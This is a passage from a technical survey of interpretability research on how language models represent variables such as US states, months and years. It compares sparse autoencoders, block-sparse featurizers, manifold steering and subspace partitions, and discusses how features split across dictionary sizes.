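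When the variable is a year, the activations of neighbouring features also carry information about its value. Suppose three features respond most strongly to 1980, 1990 and 2000, and their activations are 0, 6 and 2. Picking the largest gives 1990. Averaging the three years, weighted by activation, gives 1992.5, which is probably closer to what the model represents if the features overlap smoothly. The averaging method must also fit the variable's shape. If we number the months from 1 to 12, the average of December and January is 6.5, which is between June and July. Averaging their positions on a circle instead gives the correct result, between December and January.

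Setting the variable differs in the same way. To set State to California, a researcher switches off the Texas features and switches on the California ones. To set the year, the researcher must move the activation to another point on the curve, which changes many features by different amounts. With features like those in Llama, changing 1987 to 1992 means replacing both the decade and the last digit. Changing only the decade gives 1997, a real year but the wrong one. Raising one feature on its own may move the activation off the curve, to a point that doesn't represent any year. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single features often fails.

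The shape may also change from layer to layer. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept sums of 9 and 21 apart in questions about months, so the model was using something closer to a line of numbers than a closed circle of twelve months.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop a theory of concepts that doesn't need shapes. In it, every activation vector is a sparse sum of fixed single directions. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these directions, starting with the most common, and eventually include both a general feature and its narrower versions. They tested this on models that turn a text into a single vector. For a hierarchy of places, recovery at every level was best in their two largest dictionaries, with about 65,000 and 131,000 features.

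This is good evidence for variables like State, where one would expect separate features for individual states and perhaps a general one for all of them. It is less relevant to days and years, because the three hierarchies tested (prefixes, places and species) all branch into separate items.

### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the curve matters for interventions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

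If the model uses the curve, two answers that are far apart along it should also be far apart in the outputs. The table gives the correlation between distances along the output curve and two kinds of distance between activations:

| Questions about | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
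| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. Along the curve, the probability moved through Wednesday and Thursday in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

Both paths start and end at the same two averages, so the curve doesn't affect a complete swap from Tuesday to Friday. An interchange intervention that copies the full position from a source prompt also avoids the problem. The curve matters when a researcher goes only part of the way, or uses ordinary steering, which adds a multiple of one direction with a strength chosen by trial and error.

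Steering in a straight line can also disturb a second variable. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 or 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line from the 300 case towards the 700 case moved the mean to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curved surface moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. If the mean and the spread are separate variables in the causal model, only steering along the surface changes one without the other.

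### Degrees of belief and clusters by mutual information

Separate values can also form a shape when the model is unsure which one applies. For a variable with three values, a triangle with one value at each corner can represent any division of belief among them, with certainty at the corners and an even split at the centre. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B, using a dictionary of 16,384 features. He grouped the feature directions so that each group lay close to a subspace of a few dimensions, then fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents to the groups' activations. Thirteen groups looked promising.

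A group can resemble a triangle without representing degrees of belief, because three features that each cover a different kind of text may produce the same shape. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. To rule it out, he tested whether the position in the triangle predicts next-token probabilities better than the best single feature does. Five of the thirteen groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three comparison groups made from random features did.

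Interventions gave weaker support. Moving the activation towards a corner should make the model write the corresponding kind of text, but the scores for random groups (0.15 to 0.36) overlapped with those of most other groups. Only one of the five groups that passed the prediction test also scored high, and its 0.42 was the highest score overall. Its corners seemed to stand for text in the third, first and second person, but an automatic judge could not reliably recognize the second-person corner, so at most two of the three values of this grammatical-person variable are established.

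Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used mutual information for a more practical purpose, to describe what a set of training data would teach a model. They wanted clusters because large dictionaries split one behaviour into many narrow features. For two features $g$ and $h$, each either active or inactive on a text, they calculated a score equal to

$$\frac{H_g+H_h-H_{gh}}{\sqrt{H_gH_h}}$$

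where $H_g$ and $H_h$ are the entropies of the two features and $H_{gh}$ is the entropy of the pair taken together. They linked the top 1% of pairs, and a community detection algorithm produced 814 clusters of at least four features. In principle, mutual information also rises when features exclude each other, but the calculation for two rare features shows how small that effect is. These clusters probably group features that appear in the same texts, which is useful for describing a behaviour. For State, the method might well put Texas with cattle and oil instead of with California.

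### When features respond to several things

All these methods work on a dictionary after training, which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues consider unreliable. The main problem is that some features respond to more than one thing. For example, a feature active on both years ending in 7 and prices ending in 7 will have strong couplings to the other year and price features, so the algorithm may merge the two groups or assign the feature to the wrong one. Setting the year may then change a price as well.

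Dilution also makes grouping harder, because its mixture of positive and negative couplings gives less clearly separated groups than capture or shattering. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues place current autoencoders in the dilution regime. They describe grouping features after training as a workaround until researchers have dictionaries that treat a shape as a single unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) moves toward such dictionaries with an autoencoder that learns directions in groups.

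## Fourth view: train the dictionary to produce groups

Training an ordinary autoencoder spreads a circle of months over many features, so Bhalla and colleagues had to work out afterwards which features belong together. The alternative is to make groups the dictionary's basic units from the start. Each group, called a block, is a small set of directions that the dictionary learns and switches on together.

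Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, compared the two approaches on artificial data. Each activation vector was the sum of four out of 128 concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. For each concept, they took the unit whose activity tracked it best and measured how much of the concept's variation that unit reproduced, with 1 as a perfect score:

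| Method | Concepts occur independently | Some concepts tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same, grouped afterwards with PCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Same, grouped afterwards by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks learned in training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping features after training works fairly well when concepts are independent. It does worse when concepts tend to occur together, as they do in real text, because it relies on which features are active at the same time and so merges separate concepts. However, the test favours blocks, since each block had as many directions as the largest shape needs.

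### Why an ordinary autoencoder adds directions

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi) gives two reasons to doubt that better training could get an ordinary autoencoder to learn a compact set of features for each concept. If it could, blocks would be unnecessary.

One is geometric. Suppose a concept occupies $d$ dimensions, and the dictionary can use at most $k$ features for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To rebuild every activation of length $t$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of directions $N$ must satisfy

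$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the error. With one active feature and a concept in a plane, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a concept in four dimensions the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. Once $k$ reaches $d$, only $d$ directions are necessary and the error is zero.

The other reason applies even when enough features can be active. Adding directions within a single concept can lower the loss, just as using a "red circle" feature in place of separate features for red and circle did. Suppose a concept fills a plane, the dictionary has two perpendicular directions in that plane, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the total activation. For an activation of length 1 halfway between the two directions, the lowest possible loss is 0.131. Adding a third direction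 in the direction of that activation lowers it to 0.095.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any new direction inside the concept's space lowers the average loss if the penalty isn't too strong and the activations are spread evenly in all directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi's proof covers autoencoders with a penalty on total activation, and it assumes the best possible activations for every input, which a real encoder only approximates. Many current autoencoders have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active features. Dalili and Mahdavi say their result doesn't show that these autoencoders must fragment a concept, although the geometric argument applies to them if the fixed number is too small.

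### How a block-sparse featurizer works

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe an activation vector as a sum of points on a few low-dimensional shapes, as Bhalla and colleagues do, and design a dictionary to match. They call it a block-sparse featurizer. It has $G$ blocks, and block $g$ has a matrix $D_g$ whose $b$ rows are directions. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

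where $S$ is the set of active blocks and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates, one for each direction in the block.

The sparsity rule applies to whole blocks. The encoder computes coordinates for every block and takes each block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It then keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. Suppose three blocks have coordinates (3, 4), (4.5, 0) and (1, 1). Their norms are 5, 4.5 and 1.4, so with $k=1$ the featurizer keeps (3, 4). An ordinary autoencoder that keeps the two largest numbers would keep 4.5 and 4, which come from different blocks. It would drop the 3 and so lose the position within the first block. With a block size of 1, the featurizer becomes an ordinary autoencoder of this kind.

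Individual coordinates are not penalised and can be negative, so two of them, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, are enough for a circle centred on zero, without the constant that ordinary features need to stay positive.

Fel and colleagues built three versions. The one they use most makes the directions within each block perpendicular and reuses them in the encoder. Another learns the encoder separately, and the third replaces the fixed $k$ with a penalty on the sum of the block norms.

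An active block's norm shows how strongly the concept is present, as a feature's activation does in an ordinary dictionary, and its coordinates show where on the concept's shape the activation lies. The coordinate axes are arbitrary, because rotating them inside the block changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore collect a block's contributions across many inputs and use PCA to find the axes along which they vary most.

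They illustrate this with InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves. Each neuron, and each feature of an ordinary autoencoder, responds to a narrow range of orientations, but one block is active at every orientation, and the position within the block changes as the curve turns. For a variable such as orientation, the block is the whole feature group, and a value map can be built from the position.

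### Comparing descriptions by their length

Larger blocks always rebuild activations more accurately, so reconstruction error can't show whether blocks are better than single features. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit an activation vector with a fixed amount of error:

$$L=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(z)+L(r)+\frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The terms are the description lengths of the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error $r$, and the dictionary, whose length is divided across the $N$ vectors it describes.

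The description is shorter because it identifies active blocks instead of identifying each active feature separately. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192, each with three directions, takes about 164 bits. An ordinary autoencoder with the same number of directions (24,576) needs about 497 bits to identify 48 active features. Larger blocks also leave less error to transmit, but they have more coordinates.

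To decide how much error to allow, Fel and colleagues made the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, progressively coarser and passed them to simple classifiers. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the coarsened activations explained less than about 80% of the variation. At that level, the version with perpendicular directions gave the shortest description with blocks of two to four directions. The best block sizes for the version with a separate encoder ranged from one to three, and a size of one is an ordinary autoencoder. They trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size, because the description length changes little near the best size.

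Fel and colleagues also used the stable rank to measure how many dimensions the blocks occupy. The stable rank is 1 if a block's contributions lie along a line and equals the block size if they spread evenly in all of the block's directions. In DINOv3 it averaged between two and four, even when each block had 16 directions, so they describe the model's concepts as roughly three-dimensional.

This number depends on the measure, because the stable rank mainly reflects the strongest directions. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions, was about ten for 16-direction blocks in two of the three versions. A single angle can also take up more than the two dimensions of a circle. The InceptionV1 block needs three planes to hold 89% of its variation. The result may not apply beyond DINOv3. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot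 Foundation Models* (2026), which trains block-sparse featurizers on a model that controls a robot arm, found an average stable rank of about 5.3 for blocks of the same size.

### Blocks in language models

All of Fel and colleagues' evidence comes from vision models: DINOv3, InceptionV1 and the image generator SDXL. Images vary continuously in position, lighting and orientation, which suits blocks. They suspect that block sparsity would fit language poorly if applied directly.

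The subspace-aware autoencoder, which Dalili and Mahdavi trained on language models, is the main evidence against this suspicion. It also keeps the blocks with the largest norms, and it adds a penalty that shrinks directions a block doesn't need. On GPT-2 small, they used 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active. They compared it with three ordinary designs that had the same number of directions and of active coordinates:

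| Test | Blocks | Best ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model still predicts text from the reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Absorption on families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting a unit's activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to variables. Dalili and Mahdavi took ten families, including weekdays, months, countries and US cities, and found the block that best detects each family. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the member, such as Tuesday, from the block's six coordinates. That classifier is a value map. For the ordinary dictionaries, they used up to six features, also picked for detecting the family. This choice puts ordinary dictionaries at a disadvantage, because a feature that is active on every weekday detects weekdays well but doesn't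 identify the day. The gap might have been smaller if they had picked features for telling the days apart.

In Mistral-7B, they selected the units that respond to month names and found 77 features in an ordinary autoencoder but 8 blocks in theirs. Two blocks accounted for 67% of the block activity on month names, and inside the dominant one the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. To test a block's effect, they removed its directions from the activation vector on prompts where a month should follow. The probability of some month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. On other prompts, adding a vector from the block raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while vectors from an unrelated block or random vectors left it at 8.3% or less. These interventions show that the block affects whether the model names a month, but not that the position in the ring determines which month it names.

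Researchers have also tried regions as units in language models. *From Directions to Regions* describes each activation by the region it falls in and its offset from that region's centre, not as a sum of contributions from several concepts. On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, which consists of such sums, the method recovered 0.38 of each concept's variation, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for block-sparse featurizers. Its units still did well on facts about cities, which suggests that artificial sums of shapes are an unreliable guide to what works in a language model, although the learned mask in that test may also have helped.

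### Dividing the whole space without a dictionary

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, by Huang and Hahn, describes a method that learns groups without any list of features. It rotates the activation space and splits it into perpendicular subspaces that together span it. The subspaces are the same for all inputs, and every activation has a position in each one.

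The method relies on values that exclude each other. Suppose a three-dimensional space uses a plane for three states, each with its own direction, and the remaining axis for whether a sentence is a question. Only one state is present at a time, so in the plane all activations lie along three lines, and each has others close by. If a cut combines one axis of the plane with the question axis, the activations scatter over that new plane and the nearest one is farther away. Huang and Hahn therefore adjust the rotation $R$ to minimize the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour, summed over subspaces:

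$$\min_R\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h^{(s)}_n,\hat h^{(s)}_{n^*}\big)$$

Here $\hat h^{(s)}_n$ is the part of rotated activation $n$ that lies in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. To find the subspace sizes, the method starts with small subspaces of equal size and measures the mutual information between each pair during training. If the mutual information is too high for the pair's size, the method merges the two subspaces and training continues.

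They tested the result on GPT-2 small, using five pieces of information that earlier work had located in the model, such as the previous token and the last two digits of a year. They ran interchange interventions on one subspace at a time. If a single subspace carries the information, only swapping that subspace should have much effect. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the effect is spread across subspaces. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one has nearly all of it. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

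Their partition averaged 0.71, subspaces built from clusters of autoencoder features 0.56, and a random rotation 0.21. The average combines three versions of the score, and the lead over clusters comes from two of them:

| Effect of each subspace | Learned partition | Clusters of features |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Divided by its number of dimensions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Divided by its variance | 0.74 | 0.59 |

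Before any adjustment for size or variance, the clusters concentrated the effect as well as the partition did. This was apparently in part because they placed the information in large subspaces, which would have more effect whatever they contain. The comparison also favours the partition, because Huang and Hahn report the partition's best settings on these same tests and gave the clusters the subspace sizes the partition had found.

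Huang and Hahn also tested larger models with prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as a text in which Max Planck wins the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace of 256 dimensions affected whether the model could use its own knowledge (Physics), and another of 64 dimensions affected whether it could use the text. Because they start from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, can have at most 24 of them. A variable with few values, such as sentiment, will probably share its subspace with others. A block dictionary, by contrast, can hold thousands of blocks because they overlap and only a few are active at a time.

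### A candidate variable without named values

A learned block has a feature group and coordinates, and a researcher can set it by writing in new coordinates. In SDXL, Fel and colleagues fitted a grid to the positions that occur in a block and moved the activation from point to point, which gradually changed the generated image of a hat or a cup of coffee.

The positions in a block have no labels. A ring of seven clusters might represent the days of the week, but someone still has to identify which cluster is Monday, as Dalili and Mahdavi did with labelled examples. A block can also hold several variables. One of their GPT-2 blocks responds to days, months, years and seasons in separate parts of its space, so moving from Monday to March changes the variable as well as its value.

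Labels can also guide the training itself. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, trained 75 blocks on DINOv3, using the outlines of objects in photographs to choose the starting directions and then to adjust the blocks. Language models judged that 93.4% of pairs of images that strongly activate the same block shared a specific meaning, such as baseball gloves. The figure was 67.9% for blocks trained with the same signals but without the guided starting directions. The method is close to the second view because a person must name the objects first, and so far the evidence for it comes only from images.

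Nor does the reconstruction loss tie a block to the model's output. The work on robots tested that link by telling a model to pick up one of two objects and editing its activations so that the arm would reach for the other. The researchers searched for the smallest set of units that worked, then measured how much of the effect of replacing the full activations those units reproduced in new scenes:

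| Where they edited | Blocks edited | Effect reproduced | Single features edited | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token that produces the action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer units than single features (20.4 versus 36) but weren't clearly better at changing the action. Each block has three coordinates, so 20.4 blocks amount to about 61 numbers, which is more than the 36 for single features. There is a separate dispute about whether an intervention on a block keeps the meaning that a causal model assigns to it.

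### Block size, number of blocks and sparsity

A researcher who groups features after training can try several groupings of one dictionary. With blocks, many of these decisions come before training, and changing them means training again. (Dictionaries that arrange features in nested levels or trees also build in structure beforehand, mainly to make features cover every case they should.)

Blocks that are too small split concepts up. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their blocks from six directions to two, absorption on families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary design. Unrelated concepts can end up together when blocks are too large, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that contained up to three linear concepts. The penalty on unneeded directions helps only partly. On artificial data, it lowered the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional concepts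 from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above 1.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to fix this by mixing block sizes, but they couldn't get the mixture to train. Larger blocks have larger norms, so they were activated in place of smaller ones and came to represent the simple concepts. When the norms were corrected for size, the smallest blocks were activated instead. They calculated that a good assignment of concepts to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training never reached it.

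Changing the number of blocks didn't keep concepts whole either. In the artificial data, some shapes were divided between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts, with 128, 256 or 512 blocks for the 128 concepts. Allowing more active blocks made this worse, and with eight active blocks for four concepts, every concept was divided. A new selection rule helped by skipping a block if its directions overlap too much with those of a stronger block already selected. It raised the share of shapes that the dictionary recovered well from 77% to 90%. In block-sparse featurizers trained on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, most concepts were also spread over several blocks.

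The robotics researchers also trained blocks with a different loss, which weights errors by their effect on the model's actions, so errors in directions the model ignores are not penalized. These blocks reconstructed activations less accurately but preserved the actions better. In the steering test, they did better than ordinary blocks on the camera image (88.3%) but worse at the token that produces the action (83.9%).

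For the variable State, the hardest choice may be block size. If a model gives each of the fifty states its own perpendicular direction, blocks of three or six directions can't hold them all, and the states will be scattered over many blocks, much as they are now scattered over features. But a model may not need fifty dimensions for fifty states. Huang and Hahn trained a small network on two groups of twenty features, with at most one feature active in each group at a time, and it stored each group in five dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families, including countries and US cities but not states.

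## First dispute: does the variable survive a change of dictionary?

Besides block size, the number of features, the sparsity and even the random starting weights affect which features a dictionary learns. If State is a real part of Gemma-2-2B's computation, a researcher should be able to assemble it again from a second dictionary for the same layer, and setting it should have the same effect. Researchers disagree about whether to expect this, because the features do change from one dictionary to another.

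### From one San Francisco feature to eleven

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of several sizes on their small network. A smaller dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger one, three features covered the same text: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. They called this feature splitting and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might still arrive at a set of "true features".

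Templeton, Conerly and colleagues saw the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features unlike anything in the smallest, so a larger dictionary can add new concepts as well as finer versions of old ones.

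A feature split adds members to an existing value of the variable, while a new concept can add a missing value. Values can be missing even in very large dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. How often a concept occurred in the training text largely determined whether it had a feature. The chance was even for a concept that occurred slightly less than once in $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of features that are ever active, about 12 million in the largest dictionary. A place mentioned much less often than that probably has no feature of its own. A combination of broader features can still identify such a place, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City.

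Splitting can also make a variable available. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small. The 768-feature dictionary had one feature that responded to weekdays in general. The 49,152-feature dictionary had features for Monday, Tuesday and the other single days, and some that covered several days. The direction of the general weekday feature was close to the average of the single-day directions. No value map could read the day from that one feature, so the small dictionary was too coarse for this variable.

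### Why a sparsity penalty splits features

The sparsity penalty favours narrow features for the same reason that it favours "red circle" over separate features for red and circle. If a network represents Dallas as 3 units along a direction for Texan cities plus 4 units along a perpendicular direction for Dallas itself, separate features need 7 units of activation, while a single feature along their combined direction needs 5. If the network represents Houston in the same way, the dictionary also needs only two features, one per city, instead of three.

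Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, turns this into a general condition. In an optimal dictionary, no small change to the features lowers the loss. For two features $a$ and $b$ whose directions meet at an angle $\theta$, this requires

$$-\cos\theta\in\Big[\min_i r_i,\ \max_i r_i\Big],\qquad r_i=\frac{z_b^{(i)}}{\bar z_b}-1$$

where $z_b^{(i)}$ is the activation of $b$ on input $i$, $\bar z_b$ is its average, and $i$ runs over the inputs on which $a$ is zero. Let $a$ be "Texan city" and $b$ be "Dallas". Whenever $a$ is zero, so is $b$, which means that every $r_i$ is −1 and $\cos\theta$ must be exactly 1. The two directions would have to be identical. A general feature and a narrower version of it therefore can't both belong to an optimal dictionary.

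Features for Dallas and Houston pass easily. If Houston is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, $r_i$ ranges from −1 to 99 while Dallas is off, and any angle is allowed. Replacing the general feature with one feature per city is therefore a stable solution. (Another is absorption, in which the general feature goes silent on the cases that a narrower feature covers.)

Dorrell checked a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations among some 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text it was trained on. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, usually because one feature was active only when another was. So features that exclude each other on English web text may overlap elsewhere, and a value map that assumes they never overlap may then fail.

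In principle, the splitting never stops at a natural level. If an input activates two features, replacing them with a single feature that points in the input's direction lowers the penalty on total activation, so the best dictionary of unlimited size has up to one feature for each activation vector in the data. No feature in that dictionary corresponds to a city, let alone a state. Real dictionaries are very far from this limit. The theory also relies on the same assumptions as Dalili and Mahdavi's proof, so it may not apply to autoencoders without a penalty on total activation.

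### The five-feature example in a larger dictionary

Suppose that T2, the feature for Texan cities in the invented dictionary, splits into two features in a larger dictionary, D for Dallas and H for Houston. The Dallas prompt now gives T1 = 4 and D = 6, and a Houston prompt gives T1 = 4 and H = 6. Once D and H replace T2 in the group, the map that sums each state's activations and the map that picks the largest single feature both give the same answers as before.

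If the researcher leaves out H, ordinary prompts won't reveal the mistake. On the Houston prompt, T1 alone is enough for both maps to give Texas. But when the researcher sets the variable to California, T1 goes to 0 and C goes to 9 while H stays at 6, so the network receives Houston and California together.

A learned mask can easily make this mistake because training gives it no information about features that are zero on every training pair. Pairs that mention Dallas lead the mask to include T2, which also covers Houston, and to leave out H. The same pairs therefore produce a variable that generalizes in one dictionary but not in the other.

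Splits can also affect the two value maps differently. Suppose T2 splits into two features that are always active together at half its strength. On a sentence where T1 = 4, T2 = 6 and C = 5, both maps originally gave Texas. After the split, the activations are 4, 3, 3 and 5. The sum still gives Texas, by 10 to 5, but the largest single feature is now C, so the other map gives California. Other splits can inflate the sum. If a text names both Dallas and Houston, D and H may each be 6 where T2 alone would have been 6, which raises the total for Texas from 10 to 16.

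| What T2 becomes | Sum for each state | Largest single feature |
|---|---|---|
| The same feature | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| D and H, one active at a time | Same values once both join the group | Same values once both join the group |
| Two features, always active together at half strength | Same values once both join the group | Can switch from Texas to another state |
| D and H, both active when a text names both cities | Can overstate Texas | Same values once both join the group |

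A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post proposed checking how often the fragments of a split feature are active together. Bhalla and colleagues later used this kind of evidence to distinguish shattering from capture. The check would also show which value map to use.

In a still larger dictionary, T1 may disappear too, leaving only one feature for each city. D then carries both the city and its state. On a question about the state's capital, D and H both lead to Austin, so a value map can merge them into Texas. On a question about the county, they lead to different answers (Dallas County and Harris County). Constructive abstraction requires non-overlapping sets of features for City and State, but D would have to be in both. Replacing D with a California feature to change the state would also change the county. At this layer, the features now support the variable City, and State is available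 only as a coarser reading of it. The network hasn't changed, though, and a researcher with the smaller dictionary could still set State by itself.

### Joining dictionaries and taking features apart

Bussmann and Leask compared two GPT-2 dictionaries by moving features between them. They matched each of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary to the one with the most similar direction among the 768 in the smaller. For 657 features, the best cosine similarity was 0.7 or less. One of these responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterpart, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". When they added these 657 to the smaller dictionary one at a time, 628 reduced its reconstruction error. Of the 879 features with a closer match, 598 increased the error because they duplicated information the dictionary already represented.

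Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, extended this method, which they call stitching, to dictionaries with up to 98,304 features and to a pair for Gemma 2 2B. They linked features with similar directions and swapped each linked group as a whole. This let them move step by step from one dictionary size to the next, adding new features and then exchanging the old ones for finer versions. Some features in a larger dictionary were similar to several in the smaller one, and these looked more like combinations of the "red circle" kind than narrower versions of a single broad feature.

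A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the features themselves, used about four of its 2,304 units to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. The rugby feature included units for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of a feature's units, picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The units also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

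Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones contain features that can be divided further. In their view, no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible units, so researchers should try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

The evidence for incompleteness is strong, since the added features supply information that the smaller dictionary lacks. The evidence about indivisibility is weaker. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The second autoencoder also has its own sparsity constraint, so it may impose a structure on the directions just as the first does on activations.

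For causal variables, however, the decomposition could be useful even if it isn't unique. If the direction of D contains a part for Texas, a researcher could replace that part with the corresponding part for California and keep the rest. This would set State without changing City, even in a dictionary with no separate Texas feature. The researcher would have to run the intervention to find out whether the network then answers "Sacramento".

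### When one concept takes features from others

A researcher might hope that a sufficiently large dictionary will at least include every state. Michaud and colleagues describe a situation in which it wouldn't. They treat training as a decision about how many features to spend on each concept, with the aim of minimizing

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of features spent on it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when it occurs. If each concept needs exactly one feature, the best plan is to cover the $N$ most common concepts. A circle or a curve is different, because tiling it ever more finely keeps lowering the loss, as in their toy example.

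Suppose that a curved concept occurs on 10% of tokens and that one more feature for it would reduce the loss by 0.001 each time, or 0.0001 per token on average. A feature for Vermont might reduce the loss by 0.9 each time, but if Vermont comes up on one token in 100,000, the average reduction is 0.000009 per token. The loss is therefore lower if the dictionary uses the feature for the curve.

How far this goes depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on each concept fall as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ features. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

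$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 6.3 times as many concepts. The effect can be much worse if even one concept, the most common, is a curve. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts because that curve took up most of the remaining features.

Nobody knows the two rates for a real model. The risk also depends on the shape. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss soon levelled off and the dictionary stopped dividing the shape. This case may be more realistic, because a concept can be present more or less strongly. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show that rarer concepts lose their features.

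### Same size, different seed or sparsity

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ if training starts from different random weights, known as different seeds. To say how much, a researcher has to decide when two features count as the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three criteria: whether the directions are similar, whether the features are active on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the output in the same way. They prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and identical activity. If the output depends linearly on the activation vector through a matrix $J$, the three are related by

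$$s_{\mathrm{causal}}=\rho_{\mathrm{act}}\cdot\cos(Jd_a,\,Jd_b)$$

where $\rho_{\mathrm{act}}$ measures how similar the activations are and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the directions. The causal similarity can't be larger than the similarity of the activations.

Splitting illustrates the difference. Suppose D (Dallas) and H (Houston) have the same direction as the old T2 and divide its inputs between them, and the Dallas inputs account for 64% of T2's energy, the average of its squared activation. T2 then has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ with D and $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$ with H. A cut-off of 0.7 would match T2 to D and treat H as new, although D and H together do exactly what T2 did.

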